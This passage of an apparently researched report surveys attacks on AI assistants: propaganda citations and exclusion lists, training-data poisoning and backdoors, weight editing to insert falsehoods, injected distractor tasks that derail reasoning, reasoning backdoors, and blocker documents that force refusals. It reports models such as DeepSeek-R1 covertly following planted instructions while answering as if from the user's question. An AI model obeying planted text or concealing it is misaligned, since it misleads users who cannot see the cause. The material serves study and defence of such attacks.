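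The timing of hostile citations can also be evidence against a campaign. Latvian agencies had forecast a significant increase in covert propaganda before the October 3 election, according to Odessa Journal's *Latvian intelligence agencies expect Russian information interference in the elections*. But Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no rise in hostile citations as the election approached. They concluded that the differences between languages came mainly from how assistants retrieve sources rather than from coordinated interference. Their conclusion is supported by a comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, where Russian-language answers also cited hostile sources 20.9% of the time. This suggests that much of the problem is tied to the language rather than to a campaign against one country.

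The finding makes a last-minute push an unlikely cause of the 34.6%, but it doesn't show that assistants would withstand one, because there may have been little to withstand. Jānis Sārts, who heads the NATO centre, said in December that Latvia was no longer Russia's top priority for information operations, according to Daily Baltic's *Sārts says AI is making Russian influence operations more complex* (2026). The operation that DFRLab described two weeks before the vote targeted international trust in the Baltic states, so it may not have affected answers about the election.

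A flat rate could also occur if the influence was already in place. The NATO researchers think Latvia's Russian-language media environment, which Moscow has worked on for years, increased the number of hostile citations. That is a real effect of propaganda, but it comes mostly from outlets that Russia openly runs for human audiences. Counting sources would also miss a campaign that planted its claims on ordinary websites.

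AI companies can see which pages their systems retrieved, so they could answer more of this question than outsiders can. In April 2026, an EU official urged them to cooperate in detecting grooming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Cooperate to detect ‘LLM grooming,’ EU official tells AI companies*).

### Would an exclusion list help?

The Index proposes, as a partial solution, that assistants use a regularly updated source exclusion list to keep sites attributed to hostile states out of their searches. It tested this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, but for only one with it.

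But removing the listed sites did not improve the answers. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to support a conclusion. The test was also a rough check on whether the sites caused Claude's agreement. If they had been the main reason, removing them should have reduced it noticeably. With only 34 pairs, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

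One possible reason for the failure is that other sites carried the same claims. Miller writes that the fake rights group's material reached the models through 437 different links. Demos calls this technique synthetic laundering because it makes one source look like many. A list has to be updated for every copy, and the people making copies can register new sites cheaply.

Chatbots can more easily refuse material from a well-known outlet. Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots for material from RT and Sputnik, Russian state outlets that the EU has blocked since 2022. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied it, while Meta AI refused, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Meta AI's refusal shows that blocking is technically possible, at least when a user names the outlet.

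Blocking state-aligned sites may not be desirable for every question. Someone who wants to know what the Russian government says about a missile strike needs a Russian government source. The Index accepts citations of state-aligned sites if the assistant names the source and puts the claim in context. The hostile citations in the NATO audit were mostly to openly Russian sources, so labeling each outlet with its owner would correct the failing the researchers found without removing information. Labeling would also need a reliable list, but a mistake in it would do less damage than one in a blocklist.

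Block lists also require someone to decide which states count as hostile. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank whose website published about a hundred reports in nine days to try to make chatbots argue for Israel. An advertising firm created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. A list that covered only the West's adversaries would miss this site, even though it used the same method as they do. The flyingpenguin post treats Demos's call for block lists as a step toward state censorship. That seems excessive for a list that a company adopts voluntarily and publishes, but it is a serious objection to a secret or compulsory one.

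Alyukov and colleagues prefer to address the voids themselves. They suggest that search engines detect queries with little reliable coverage, warn the chatbot, and work with news organizations to fill the gaps. Because the warning would depend on the quality of the search results and not on which government had paid for them, it could also cover false claims from sites that nobody had listed yet.

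## Can training data be poisoned so that a model repeats falsehoods?

A source exclusion list can keep a propaganda site out of an assistant's search results, but it can't remove what the model has already learned from that site. Anyone who publishes on the web can try to influence what models learn, not only the networks suspected of LLM grooming.

A falsehood learned in training can affect everyone who asks about the subject, whereas a poisoned document in a search collection affects only the questions for which the system fetches it. A fetched document also often leaves a citation that a reader can check. An answer learned in training has none, because a model can't normally trace a sentence back to the texts behind it. The falsehood is also harder to remove. An operator can delete a bad page from a collection in minutes, but what a model learns is spread across billions of internal numbers,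 called weights, and the surest remedy is to retrain it without the bad text. However, an attacker who poisons training data has to wait for the next model, can't easily check whether the text got in, and competes with the rest of the training data.

### Does poison survive later training?

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training), then train it to be a helpful assistant (post-training). They check the much smaller post-training dataset more carefully. Outsiders can tamper with pre-training data far more easily, so the effects of their poisoned data have to survive post-training.

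Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran the first controlled test of poisoning that covered both pre-training and post-training. They pre-trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then gave the models two rounds of post-training, one on sample answers and one on pairs of better and worse answers.

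One of their attacks needed no trigger. It used invented conversations in which an assistant always favored the same side of a comparison. Fifty comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other 50 were factual, and the favored answer was always wrong (for example, that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest). The attack counted as successful if, on questions it hadn't seen in training, the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite answer.

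After post-training, the poisoned models still favored the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. One of the largest models wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave a false area for each state.

This attack needed a lot of poisoned data at the rate tested. That rate, 0.1%, amounts to 100 million tokens, or about a million for each comparison if they had equal shares. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether less would work. They did test lower rates for an availability attack, a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish. At 0.1%, it worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and it clearly survived post-training even at 0.001%. A third backdoor, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety after post-training.

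### Poisoned medical text

In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues reported a 4.8% rise in harmful output. According to Tangermann in *Poison the AI Well*, the rise came from an experiment with vaccine misinformation, in which the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate.

Tangermann describes this as the whole model falling apart, which greatly exaggerates such a small rise. But the poisoned models still scored normally on medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would have had no warning. Those benchmarks cover medicine broadly, and probably few of their questions depend on the poisoned claims.

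The researchers also built a filter that checks a model's statements against a database of known medical relationships. NYU Langone, the medical center where the team works, reports that the filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation, which means about 8% would get through. The figure also doesn't measure how often the filter would flag correct advice, which matters just as much to a doctor using it.

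### Why a fixed number of documents matters

These studies measured poison as a percentage of the training data. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to supply more poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether larger models take more poisoned documents to attack. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 of these documents, but 100 were not enough.

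The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. The table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed for each model if the attack had always required 0.0035% of the training tokens. The last row is for a hypothetical larger model.

| Training text | Documents needed at a fixed 0.0035% | Documents needed at a fixed count |
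|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
| 40 billion | about 830 | 250 |
| 140 billion | about 2,900 | 250 |
| 260 billion | about 5,400 | 250 |
| 10 trillion (hypothetical) | about 208,000 | 250, if the pattern continues |

One person could write 250 web pages, but 208,000 would take an organized campaign. A larger training dataset also gives the attacker more places to put poisoned documents.

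In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also largely determined the success of a backdoor that switches the model from English to German and of one added during fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning experiments, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. However, further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether any of their pre-training backdoors would survive realistic post-training. The stage of training may also matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to gibberish and language-switching text depended on both its size and how far its training had progressed.

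### Beliefs have competition

The 250-document result concerns backdoors and doesn't show that 250 documents can make a model repeat a falsehood. A backdoor trigger is usually a string that appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other text contradicts the association the attacker plants. Many pages contradict a false claim about the capital of France, and a larger collection contains more of them. The number of documents needed to plant a falsehood might therefore grow with the collection, at least for well-known facts.

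*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) measured this competition by further training existing models of up to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 subjects, varying the share that were false. The models preferred the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, and 27–33% of the time when half were. The rate passed 55% only when at least 90% were false, although the study's abstract gives that figure for a range starting at 50%. An attacker could reach such a large share on an obscure topic, but would struggle to do so on a famous one.

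Researchers who implant false beliefs use far more than 250 documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 generated documents for each false fact in its main comparison models, though this number was a choice and not a measured minimum. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), implanting worked better when the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly, while realism and the apparent credibility of the source had much less effect. A filter that looks for crude or unprofessional writing could therefore miss the most effective poisoned documents.

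The best evidence on how poisoning affects beliefs in models of different sizes comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. For the smallest model, 0.01% poison works out to about 260,000 tokens, and this raised its preference for the favored company by 9.5 percentage points. For the 709-million-parameter model, 0.001% works out to about 284,000 tokens, which raised its preference by 11.1 points. Similar amounts of poison thus had similar effects, even though the larger model was trained on about 11 times as much text.

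This suggests that a fixed amount of poisoned data may also be enough to shift a preference before post-training. But ordinary text contradicts a preference for Boeing much less often than it contradicts a false claim about a capital city. A shift of 11 points is also small compared with the effect of a backdoor that works almost every time.

Post-training then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest rate, 0.1%, 7.4 of the 18.6 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 of 19.0 in the largest. When the poison had no question-and-answer labels, which makes it harder to filter, no effect remained in the largest model. This is hard to reconcile with the persistent bias that Zhang and colleagues found in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies used different post-training data, which may explain the discrepancy. Neither study shows what would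 happen in a commercial model, which is far larger and goes through much more post-training.

### From a comment box to the training set

An attacker also has to get the poison into the training data. Zhang and colleagues pointed to Wikipedia, estimating that edits there could poison 0.27% of their training collection. But Wikipedia's share varies between collections, and in Dolma 3, a recent one, it makes up only 0.067% of documents. Graf and colleagues therefore looked at comment sections across the web. They estimated the chance that poison aimed at a random page would reach a training set by multiplying three shares:

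- 3.4% of the pages had comments.
- 71.9% of the simulated comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters for language and quality.

The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final collection would have to start with about 190,000. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker can skip them and comment on only about 6,500, which automated posting could easily handle.

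The attack is harder than this suggests, because the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 comments would contain only a small fraction as much poisoned text. The researchers also posted nothing on real sites, where spam protection and moderators would stop some comments.

Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. The rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change beliefs, because a clear false sentence keeps its meaning when paraphrased. Developers could instead remove comments from web pages before training, or filter them separately from the rest of the page.

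### Editing a finished model

Someone with a copy of an open model can make it repeat falsehoods without poisoning its training data. Knowledge editing changes chosen facts by altering a model's weights directly. Researchers developed it to correct errors and update old information without expensive retraining, but an attacker could use it to insert a falsehood and then upload the altered model to a site where developers share models.

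An edit keeps a fact's subject and relation but replaces its object. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing "vaccines contain antigens" to "vaccines contain microchips". One method, ROME, finds the part of the network that stores the fact and writes the new association there. Another, fine-tuning, trains a single layer on the false claim. A third method worked best overall, but it only places the claim in the prompt without changing any weights, so it is closer to the false-context attack in Xmera.

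The study tested five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all now old. It asked each edited model a standard question, a reworded one and one that used another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for vaccines. Averaged over the five models, these are the shares of answers that repeated the falsehood:

| Method and type of claim | Standard question | Reworded question | Another name for the subject |
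|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, common knowledge | 74% | 49% | 50% |
| ROME, specialist | 65% | 48% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning, common knowledge | 60% | 45% | 49% |
| Fine-tuning, specialist | 51% | 37% | 32% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that falsehoods about common knowledge are easier to insert than specialist ones. With ROME, the gap is large only when the question uses another name for its subject, so the model often learned to repeat the specialist claim without connecting it to anything else. The reworded question is also flawed, because the study's example asks what people claim vaccines contain, and an unedited model could truthfully answer "microchips".

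A single edit barely changed the models' scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reached a similar result by altering 1.1% of a model's weights. It tested 1,025 false biomedical facts, and the model still performed about as well on other biomedical tasks. Users who download a model from an unknown source therefore can't rely on its benchmark scores to rule out such edits.

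### Looking for a planted belief

An auditor who suspects a particular falsehood can ask the model about it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested how well this works. They trained eight models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "Berlin is the capital of France." When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time.

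In a guessing game, the models then answered seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used only those answers to pick one of eight cities as a country's capital. Training on the falsehoods raised the share of games in which the rule picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. But overall accuracy fell by up to 26.4 points, because the poisoned answers also led the rule to pick other wrong cities. Asking the models directly therefore overstated how often the planted answer would become the final choice, and did not reveal the other errors.

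Correcting the falsehood didn't necessarily repair the damage. After further training on the true capitals, one poisoned model preferred the right answer at least 96.4% of the time when asked directly. But its accuracy in the game was only 10.8%, slightly worse than guessing, while a clean model with the same extra training scored 88.4%. In that test, the false statements had replaced the true ones. When they appeared alongside the true ones instead, the corrected model scored 82.7%. This case is closer to a real attack, since someone who adds pages to the web can't usually delete the accurate ones.

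Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After this training, 15 of 36 answers about the fires mentioned arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the figure 183, so an auditor searching for that number would have missed the other 8 false answers. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text, far more than an outsider could expect to supply to a commercial model.

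Broad tests are even less likely to find a planted bias. *PoisonForge* (2026) poisoned 1% of the examples used to train 12 open models to follow instructions. In its most effective setup for each model, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12, and standard benchmark scores fell by at most one point.

Researchers have made more progress in finding backdoors. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters and tested whether a defender with access to the weights, but not the training data, could find the trigger. Three methods that searched for the trigger using the model's internals never found it. Trying about 24,000 candidates and ranking them by effect found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates. A defender could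 try every token in a model's vocabulary this way, but not every possible phrase. A model that has learned to repeat a falsehood without a trigger gives an auditor no trigger to find, so the auditor has to guess which of the model's beliefs someone might have wanted to change.

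## How can a model's reasoning be sabotaged?

An attacker can make a model give a wrong answer by disrupting its reasoning, without changing any of its beliefs. When a question takes several steps, disrupting one may be enough, and a reasoning trace contains many steps to target.

### How a bad step reaches the answer

Suppose a teacher buys 3 boxes of 24 pencils, gives 2 pencils to each of 30 pupils and asks an assistant how many are left. In a correct trace, the model calculates 3 × 24 = 72 and 30 × 2 = 60, then subtracts to get 12. If it writes 62 instead of 72 in the first step and does everything else correctly, it will answer 2, because the later steps use the 62 without rechecking it.

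A competing task can lead a model to a wrong answer even when its arithmetic is correct. Someone might add a sentence asking how many boxes the teacher would need to give every pupil 3 pencils. The trace then also contains 30 × 3 = 90 and 90 ÷ 24 = 3.75, which rounds up to 4 boxes. If the model gives 4 as its final answer, it has answered the added question instead of the teacher's.

Small disturbances matter more in long solutions. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the model never corrects itself, a 20-step solution is right about 82% of the time. An attack that lowers the chance per step to 97% cuts the overall chance to about 54%. But reasoning models often check their work, so a longer solution also gives them more chances to recover.

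### Irrelevant sentences

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that an attacker could add to any mathematics problem without changing its answer. Their method, CatAttack, searches mostly on a cheaper model because reasoning models are slow and expensive to query. It started with 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3, which doesn't write a long reasoning trace, had solved. Another model added text to each problem and revised that text for up to 20 rounds, stopping if V3 got the problem wrong. This worked on 574 problems, and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, then failed on 114 of those altered problems.

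People checked the 114 and found that only 60% had kept the original meaning, so the rest were not fair tests. R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those that had kept it. That leaves about 55 genuine failures, or 3.4% of the problems the search started with.

From these failures, the researchers took three additions that would fit any problem: advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question asking whether the answer might be near a particular number. On 225 sampled problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, or about seven more wrong answers. A problem counted as a failure if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer. The error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's output reached 8%, nearly three times its normal rate.

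According to the abstract, this is an increase of more than 300%, but tripling is an increase of 200%. The abstract also states that the cat sentence alone more than doubles the chance of an error. But if the results list the sentences in the same order as the examples, the cat sentence had no effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's error rate by only 24%.

The suggested number worked best on R1, doubling its error rate, but it isn't really irrelevant to the problem. In one geometry problem, the right answer was 61 and the added question suggested 175. R1 reached a contradiction in its working, then settled on 175 because the problem had suggested it. This looks more like deference to the user than distraction.

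Many newer models can ignore irrelevant information. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open models on four-step deductions surrounded by irrelevant rules. Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20b and several others still answered every question correctly with 128 irrelevant rules. DeepSeek-R1-14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules, so the weakness depends heavily on the model.

### A second task in the prompt

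Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, gave models much more to be distracted by. The Amazon researchers planted whole tasks in the prompt, of five types:

- competition mathematics from the AIME, a US contest for high-school students
- competitive programming problems
- logic puzzles, in which the solver matches people to houses and pets from a list of clues
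- sequences of brackets to complete
- simple arithmetic with random numbers

Each planted task came with an order that conflicted with the user's request, such as an order to always choose a particular wrong option. The attacker could add text to the prompt but couldn't see the system prompt or the model's internals. For comparison, the researchers also planted orders without a task. The table shows some accuracy figures for two of the five kinds of work they tested.

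| Model and test | No attack | Order only | Order and arithmetic | Order and programming problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general knowledge | 99% | 89% | 90% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1, general knowledge | 89% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Qwen-3-8B, general knowledge | 84% | 2% | under 1% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tool use | 55% | 53% | 54% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1, tool use | 50% | 46% | 38% | 9% |
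| Qwen-3-8B, tool use | 56% | 55% | 44% | 36% |

The near-zero scores on general knowledge are weak evidence of distraction, even though they look like the strongest results. The questions have four options, so a distracted model that guessed would still get about a quarter of them right. R1 scored near zero because it followed the instruction, which it did with or without a task to solve.

Tool use gives better evidence, because there the added task clearly made a difference of its own. An order alone did little harm, but adding a programming problem lowered R1's result from 46% to 9%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe tool use as the least affected test, which is true only of the total losses.

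Simple arithmetic was often enough to distract the models, and harder tasks were not consistently more distracting. Being larger didn't protect Qwen-3-8B, which generally did worse than Qwen-3-4B.

The position of the planted text mattered more. Accuracy fell by an average of 60.4% when the text came at the end of the prompt, 52.5% in the middle and 48.7% at the start. The models seem to give extra weight to whatever they read last, and a malicious browser add-on that can append text to a user's message could exploit this. The study's headline loss of "up to 60%" is the average for the end position, and some models lost far more on particular tests.

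### Hidden manipulation and off-topic answers

Zhang, Xu and colleagues had another model read the reasoning traces and answers of distracted models. In 75% of R1's cases, R1 followed the planted instruction in its trace, but its answer read as if it came from the user's question alone. The share was between 30% and 54% for the other five models.

The researchers call this covert compliance. The term may suggest more intent than the evidence supports, because at least one of their planted instructions also told the model not to mention it. In some cases, the model may have left it out simply because it was following that instruction. Either way, the user gets a corrupted answer with no sign of the cause.

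The same mechanism also produces off-topic answers. If the reasoning trace turns to the planted task and never returns, the user gets a solution to that task instead of an answer to their question. Milder cases are also common. When the researchers planted logic puzzles in mathematics problems, 87% of Claude's answers followed the planted instruction or spent words on the puzzle, yet 69% of its answers were correct. At least 56% must therefore have been both correct and partly off topic.

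An attacker can also leave the task alone and plant criteria that change how the model decides, as *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) describes. For example, if a user asks an assistant to pick out fraudulent emails, one email might contain an invented rule that only messages with spelling mistakes count as fraud. The assistant still sorts emails, so a defense that looks for a change of task can miss the attack. The model's measured attention to the original instruction fell under this attack, but by less than when the attacker replaced the task, and measuring it requires access to the model's internals.

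### Training a model to ignore planted tasks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also trained four open models to resist this attack. They inserted tasks into ordinary prompts, collected answers from several strong reasoning models and kept those that stayed on the user's question. This gave them about 5,100 examples for the models to imitate and 1,500 pairs in which one answer was better than the other.

Training on both the good examples and the pairs raised Qwen-3-8B's accuracy under attack from 4.5% to 57.8%. The study's conclusion reports this as a rise from 4.9% to 57.8% in the model's AIME score, but in its tables the figures are for general-knowledge questions, averaged over three kinds of planted task. AIME problems were one of the distractions. The 4.9% is the accuracy of a version trained only on the pairs, which barely improved, so almost all the benefit came from imitating good examples.

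The training lowered accuracy without an attack only slightly, from 84% to 82%. But the trained model still lost about 24 points under attack, and the method worked much less well on another model, DeepSeek-Llama-8B, whose accuracy rose from 30% to 39%. The training also used the same kinds of task as the test, so the results don't show that the model would ignore a kind of task it hadn't seen, let alone resist an attack designed to beat the training.

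### Backdoors in the reasoning

An attacker can use a backdoor to prepare the sabotage in advance and leave most answers unchanged. BadChain (2024) was an early example. *DarkMind* (2025) moved the trigger into the model's own reasoning, and ShadowCoT and the "unthinking" attack appeared the same year. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) instead poisons the traces that developers use to train reasoning models.

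| Attack | What the attacker alters | What sets it off | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadChain | Worked examples in the prompt | A rare phrase in the question | The prompt |
| DarkMind | The behavior of a customized assistant | A symbol, letter or common word in the trace | Control of the assistant's setup |
| ShadowCoT | A small share of the model's weights | The model's internal state during reasoning | A copy of the model |
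| Unthinking | Whether the model reasons before answering | A trigger phrase or specially written text | Training data or the prompt |
| Thought-Transfer | Reasoning traces in the training data | A question of the targeted kind | Training data |

BadChain's examples teach the model to add a bad step whenever the trigger appears. Rajeev and colleagues note that the step resembles an operation common in similar problems, so it doesn't look out of place, and its error carries through the rest of the solution. In the pencil problem, the poisoned examples might lead the model to double the final result. The attacker still has to get the rare phrase into the user's question, and a careful user might notice it.

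DarkMind doesn't need a trigger in the user's question, because the trigger can appear in the model's own reasoning. It could be a multiplication sign, for example, which isn't in the teacher's question but appears when the model writes 3 × 24. The model then adds or changes a step. A filter that checks only the question won't detect the attack because the question is ordinary. Users are most exposed when a stranger has set up the assistant, as with customized assistants that people share online.

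ShadowCoT alters a small part of the network so that it detects certain stages of reasoning and steers them toward a wrong but coherent conclusion. As with knowledge editing, the attacker needs a copy of the model.

The unthinking attack makes a model skip its reasoning. Reasoning models use special markers to separate the reasoning trace from the answer. An attacker can interfere with these markers so that the model behaves as if it had finished reasoning and answers immediately. This does little harm on a question about a capital city, but more harm on a problem that takes 20 steps. The attacker can plant this behavior through poisoned training examples or cause it by adding text to the prompt.

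*Thought-Transfer* shows that poisoned training traces can affect a model's answers to questions on subjects the poisoned examples didn't cover. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The poisoned models also scored 10% to 15% better on three standard reasoning tests, so a developer comparing datasets by those scores might prefer the poisoned one. Models that rated each trace for signs of tampering caught a useful share of the poisoned traces, but they also flagged so many clean ones that removing every flagged trace would have damaged the training data.

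### Does more reasoning protect?

OpenAI published the most encouraging evidence. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much computation the models spent on reasoning. In the main experiments, the model had to add or multiply two numbers or solve a harder mathematics problem. The prompt also contained a marked passage that the attacker controlled and the model was told to ignore. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer.

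One attack filled the passage with examples of problems answered in the way the attacker wanted. Adding examples made the attack more successful, but for any number of examples, its success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, the success rate first rose with longer reasoning and then fell. The researchers think the model needed some reasoning to work out the attacker's pattern.

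Longer reasoning also helped against an attacking language model that had up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. In a test closer to ordinary use, the model answered factual questions using a web page that contained planted instructions to output a single code word. Attack success rates fell to zero in most settings as reasoning increased. The models had received no special training against these attacks.

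An attacker can make a model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this and made o1-mini considerably easier to attack, though o1-preview resisted it much better. Operators can at least watch for unusually short reasoning traces, which would also help against the unthinking attack.

The study's conditions limit how far its results apply. Zaremba and colleagues explain that a model can apply rules only if the rules are clear, the model knows them, and it can tell instructions from data. Their experiments show that reasoning helps with applying the rules. In the arithmetic tasks, the prompt already identified the passage to ignore. Planted text on a web page is rarely labeled, and longer reasoning may not help a model that has no grounds to distrust it.

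*Beyond Content Safety* (2026) argues that longer and more complex reasoning traces give attackers more opportunities. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Lost in the Noise*, where they added unhelpful material to 11 sets of test questions. Accuracy fell as the models wrote longer traces. Tools such as a search function and a calculator improved results on clean questions, but when the extra material was present, models with tools did worse than models without them. The researchers suggest that the models with tools trusted the material too much and carried early mistakes from one step of a plan to the next.

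However, a model may write a long trace because it is already confused, so the link between length and error doesn't prove that length caused the errors. The study's largest drop, up to 80%, also depends on the type of average. It is based on the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. An ordinary average of the same model's scores falls from 48 to 27, or about 45%. That model is small, with 8 billion parameters, and all the models tested date from 2025.

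Images pose a similar difficulty. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that reasoning models generally mentioned irrelevant objects in a picture more often than the models they were built from, especially in wrong answers. This may partly be because a model that writes more tends to mention more of everything, but the researchers also saw models using the irrelevant objects as evidence in their reasoning.

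### What persists in the models of 2026

Irrelevant text still changes some answers, but more selectively than the early results suggest. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of test questions and asked each question 20 times with them and 20 times without. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four tests, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

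These averages combine larger drops on some questions with gains on others, which partly cancel out. On the tenth of questions with the largest drops in one test, GPT-5.4's score fell 26 points and GPT-5.5's fell 10, after a correction for chance variation. Even 10 tokens of nonsense had a measurable effect.

Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced the losses, but going from medium to high did not reduce them any further on the worst questions. At high effort, the extra text caused almost no calculation errors, but GPT-5.4 still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Checking the arithmetic won't correct these mistakes.

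The affected questions were almost completely different from one model to the next. An attacker who disrupts GPT-5.4 with nonsense on a particular question therefore learns almost nothing about whether it would disrupt GPT-5.5. An attacker is also unlikely to stumble on a sentence that works on every model, although a deliberate search like CatAttack's might have a better chance.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion about reasoning by adding typing errors to the questions. GPT-5.4 lost about 15 points on average in thinking mode, compared with about 9 in standard mode. The size of that gap is uncertain because each task had only 100 questions. The two results may also be compatible. Nonsense in front of a question leaves the question intact, but typing errors damage it, so a model can misread a word and then reason carefully from the wrong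 problem.

False claims remain much more damaging than clutter. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one misleading sentence to medical questions, such as an invented guideline supporting a wrong option. They counted an attack as successful when a model answered the original question correctly but the altered one incorrectly. The table shows how often this happened at two levels of reasoning effort.

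| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.6% (none) | 36.1% (medium) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.6% (low) | 39.9% (medium) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7% (low) | 65.0% (high) |

More reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly more resistant to the misleading sentence and Gemini slightly less. Gemini was the most accurate model without an attack, at 83.5% with high effort, but scored only 29.9% with the sentence added. Clinical reviewers judged that the original answer was still right after the addition in 84% of the cases they checked. Some of the failures may therefore be reasonable answers, but the other 16% of cases are too few to explain most of them.

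The models did far better when the prompt also contained a true statement supporting the right option. The stronger commercial models then abandoned fewer than 10% of their correct answers, even though the prompt included a false claim for every wrong option. Reasoning seems to require some correct information to start from, which a single false sentence doesn't provide.

Neither the random text nor the medical claims included a competing task, so these tests don't show whether models like GPT-5.5 still follow planted puzzles as R1 did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already resisted most of these puzzles in 2025, which suggests that the severe failures were a weakness of particular models rather than an unavoidable result of reasoning.

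## How can an attacker make an assistant refuse or waste its effort?

Some attackers only need to stop an assistant from answering. For example, a restaurant owner with bad reviews may be satisfied if an assistant says it can't find enough information about the place. Other attackers make an assistant do so much extra work that its answers become slow or expensive.

Refusals also attract less suspicion than false answers. Nobody can fact-check "I don't know", and assistants often refuse for innocent reasons.

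### One document that blocks an answer

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that a single planted "blocker" document can make a RAG system decline a chosen question. As in PoisonedRAG, the document begins with a copy of the question. The search fetched it more than 97% of the time and never fetched a blocker written for a different question. The rest of the document has to make the model decline despite the four genuine passages it usually reads alongside the blocker.

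The researchers tried to make the system give one of three excuses for not answering: that it lacked information, that an answer could be harmful, or that an answer could be misleading. They tested three ways of producing the blocking text against six small open models. The ranges below cover all models, excuses and collections, and include only questions the system answered before the attack.

| Method | What it does | Questions blocked |
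|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | Orders the model to ignore the other passages and refuse | 5–90% |
| Text by another model | GPT-4 Turbo writes a short passage meant to lead to a refusal | 1–53% |
| Automatic search | Swaps tokens at random and keeps those that bring the reply closer to a refusal | 28–73% |

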